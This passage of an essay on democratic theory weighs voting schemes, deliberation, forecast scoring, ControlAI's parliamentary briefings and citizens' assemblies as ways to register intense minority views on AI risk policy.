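The immigration proposition came closest to a different result. It failed by 136 to 130 under majority voting and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. Casella and Sanchez also measured welfare in the 10,000 simulated votes they ran for each scheme by resampling their respondents. On their scale, deciding by coin toss scores 0 on average, and giving every proposition to the side with more points scores 100. These are averages over four assumptions about how people use their votes:

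| Result | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 306 | 313 |
| Simulations in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Welfare score under majority voting | 71 | 94 |
| Welfare score under the scheme | 85 | 98 |
| Simulations with a minority win that lowered welfare | 11% | 31% |

The last row counts only simulations in which a minority won something. Quadratic voting looks worse there partly because majority voting did so well in its sample that there was little left to gain. When the researchers combined the two samples, each scheme lowered welfare in 13 to 14 per cent of these simulations.

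The welfare scores are based on the points, so they can't show whether a minority deserved to win. One respondent might give immigration 70 points because her husband could be deported, and another because he believes immigrants are responsible for most of the crime in his city. If his side wins, he is scored as gaining 70 even if he is wrong about crime and the new law doesn't make him safer.

### Influence through reasons

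Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept unequal influence over other people's votes when it comes from political skill or an ability to give good reasons, and works through those people's judgement. They object to influence that comes from threats, bribes, manipulation, charisma, reputation or the strength of an organised group. Their test is whether the voter has thought rationally about reasons stated in public and accepted them. If she has, her vote expresses her own view, and the person who persuaded her has taken none of her power. They admit they have no way of measuring this.

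A public hearing comes closer to meeting the criterion than a vote trade does, and it treats the illustrator and the parent differently. The illustrator can bring her financial accounts, and the committee can work out what a pause or a compensation fund would be worth to her. The parent has to explain why he expects a pause to lower the risk by 4 percentage points, and the committee can call someone who disagrees. If he can say only that he feels certain, the committee members have no reason to change their minds.

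Published forecasts go further, because scoring them can penalise exaggeration. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who thinks an event is 60 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.24 if she says 60 per cent, and 0.33 if she says 90 per cent to attract attention. How much she cares about the result doesn't affect her score. Nobody could usefully score a forecast of extinction, but officials could score campaigners and sceptics on nearer questions, such as whether testers will find an AI that evades shutdown.

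Shapiro doubts that deliberation can remain a contest of reasons once power depends on it. Juries often have to be unanimous, which is supposed to make jurors talk through the evidence. But a stubborn juror with time to spare can get agreement by outlasting the others, even without a better argument. Similarly, people with intense preferences and plenty of money can use rules meant to encourage discussion to bargain for what they want. Shapiro would rather have two strong parties argue in public and let voters choose between them.

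Others think deliberation can properly include bargaining. In *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy*, Mansbridge, Bohman and colleagues (2010) argue that people may bring their own interests into a discussion as long as they are constrained by fairness and treat the absence of coercion as an ideal. They also count fully cooperative negotiation as a form of deliberation and think discussion and voting can complement each other.

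This makes room for the illustrator, who should not have to pretend to speak for the whole economy. It does less to answer Shapiro, since the crank on the jury won't follow the ideal just because philosophers recommend it. A safer arrangement is to let committees question people and publish what they learn, but give no participant a veto. A campaigner who refuses to compromise then cannot delay anything, and legislators still decide by an ordinary vote.

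### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has tried to win over British politicians mainly by talking to them. García Martínez reports giving 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, nearly all of them to parliamentarians in person. The group asked each parliamentarian to support a short statement, which says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on extinction risk and that superintelligence would endanger national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Early on, staff and MPs predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

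lgonza reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Almost half of those who were not already supporters when they met the group went on to sign. The group's British subscribers also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza estimates that these produced only five to ten signatures. The emails mostly showed that constituents cared, while a briefing gave a politician an argument and a chance to question it. The figures come from people close to the campaign, and politicians who agree to a meeting may be easier to persuade than those who only receive an email.

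The briefings only partly meet Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion. The statement and its signatories' names are public, but the conversations were private, usually with two people from ControlAI. A politician could ask hard questions without hearing how a sceptic would have answered them. The ministers who met the industry hundreds of times heard its case without hearing how campaigners like ControlAI would have replied.

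Reputation also played a part. The statement opens with Nobel laureates, and ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among its supporters. García Martínez says recruitment became easier after 40 or 50 people had signed, because MPs saw colleagues they trusted getting involved. It can be sensible to listen to an expert or a well-informed colleague, but if the hundredth signatory joined because the first 50 had, the signature adds little evidence that the warning is true.

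A signature also does not show that someone agrees with the parent. A peer who worries about national security could support binding regulation while thinking extinction very unlikely. ControlAI itself wants to go further than the statement and prohibit superintelligence for the foreseeable future.

The campaign has brought the argument into public debate. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates, including one on an international moratorium, in which members raised the threat from superintelligence and pressed ministers on whether they would consider a ban. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, supported by 11 others from three parties, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let the government order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza wrote in May. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized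 as a national and global security threat?* that the former MP Luciana Berger was leading the campaign in the Lords in July.

Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, also credits the group with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The witnesses named in the report include two people from ControlAI and others from organisations that have long warned about AI. Parliamentarians who wanted to test the forecast would also need to question people like the superforecasters who argued for eight weeks and still put the risk near 0.1 per cent.

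### A panel chosen by lot

The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose ordinary people by lot, so participation doesn't depend on who asks for a meeting. The members question experts from several sides and then make recommendations. In 2024, Belgium convened a panel of 60 people on AI, who advised the government during its presidency of the Council of the European Union.

People can't get onto such a panel by caring more, although those who care more may be more willing to accept an invitation. If one person in five shares the parent's forecast, a panel of 60 will have about 12 members who do, whether they are terrified or calm. They can change the recommendations only by persuading some of the other members.

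Shapiro objects that citizens' juries have no authority to decide anything, so it is unclear why anyone should pay attention to them. But a panel without that authority is also less worth capturing, and a government that rejects its advice can at least be asked to explain why.

Choosing people by lot can also leave out a small group with a great deal at stake. If one person in 1,000 is an illustrator, a panel of 60 has a 94 per cent chance of including none. The organisers would have to invite some illustrators to give evidence, or the panel might recommend a policy on AI and copyright without meeting anyone whose income depended on it.
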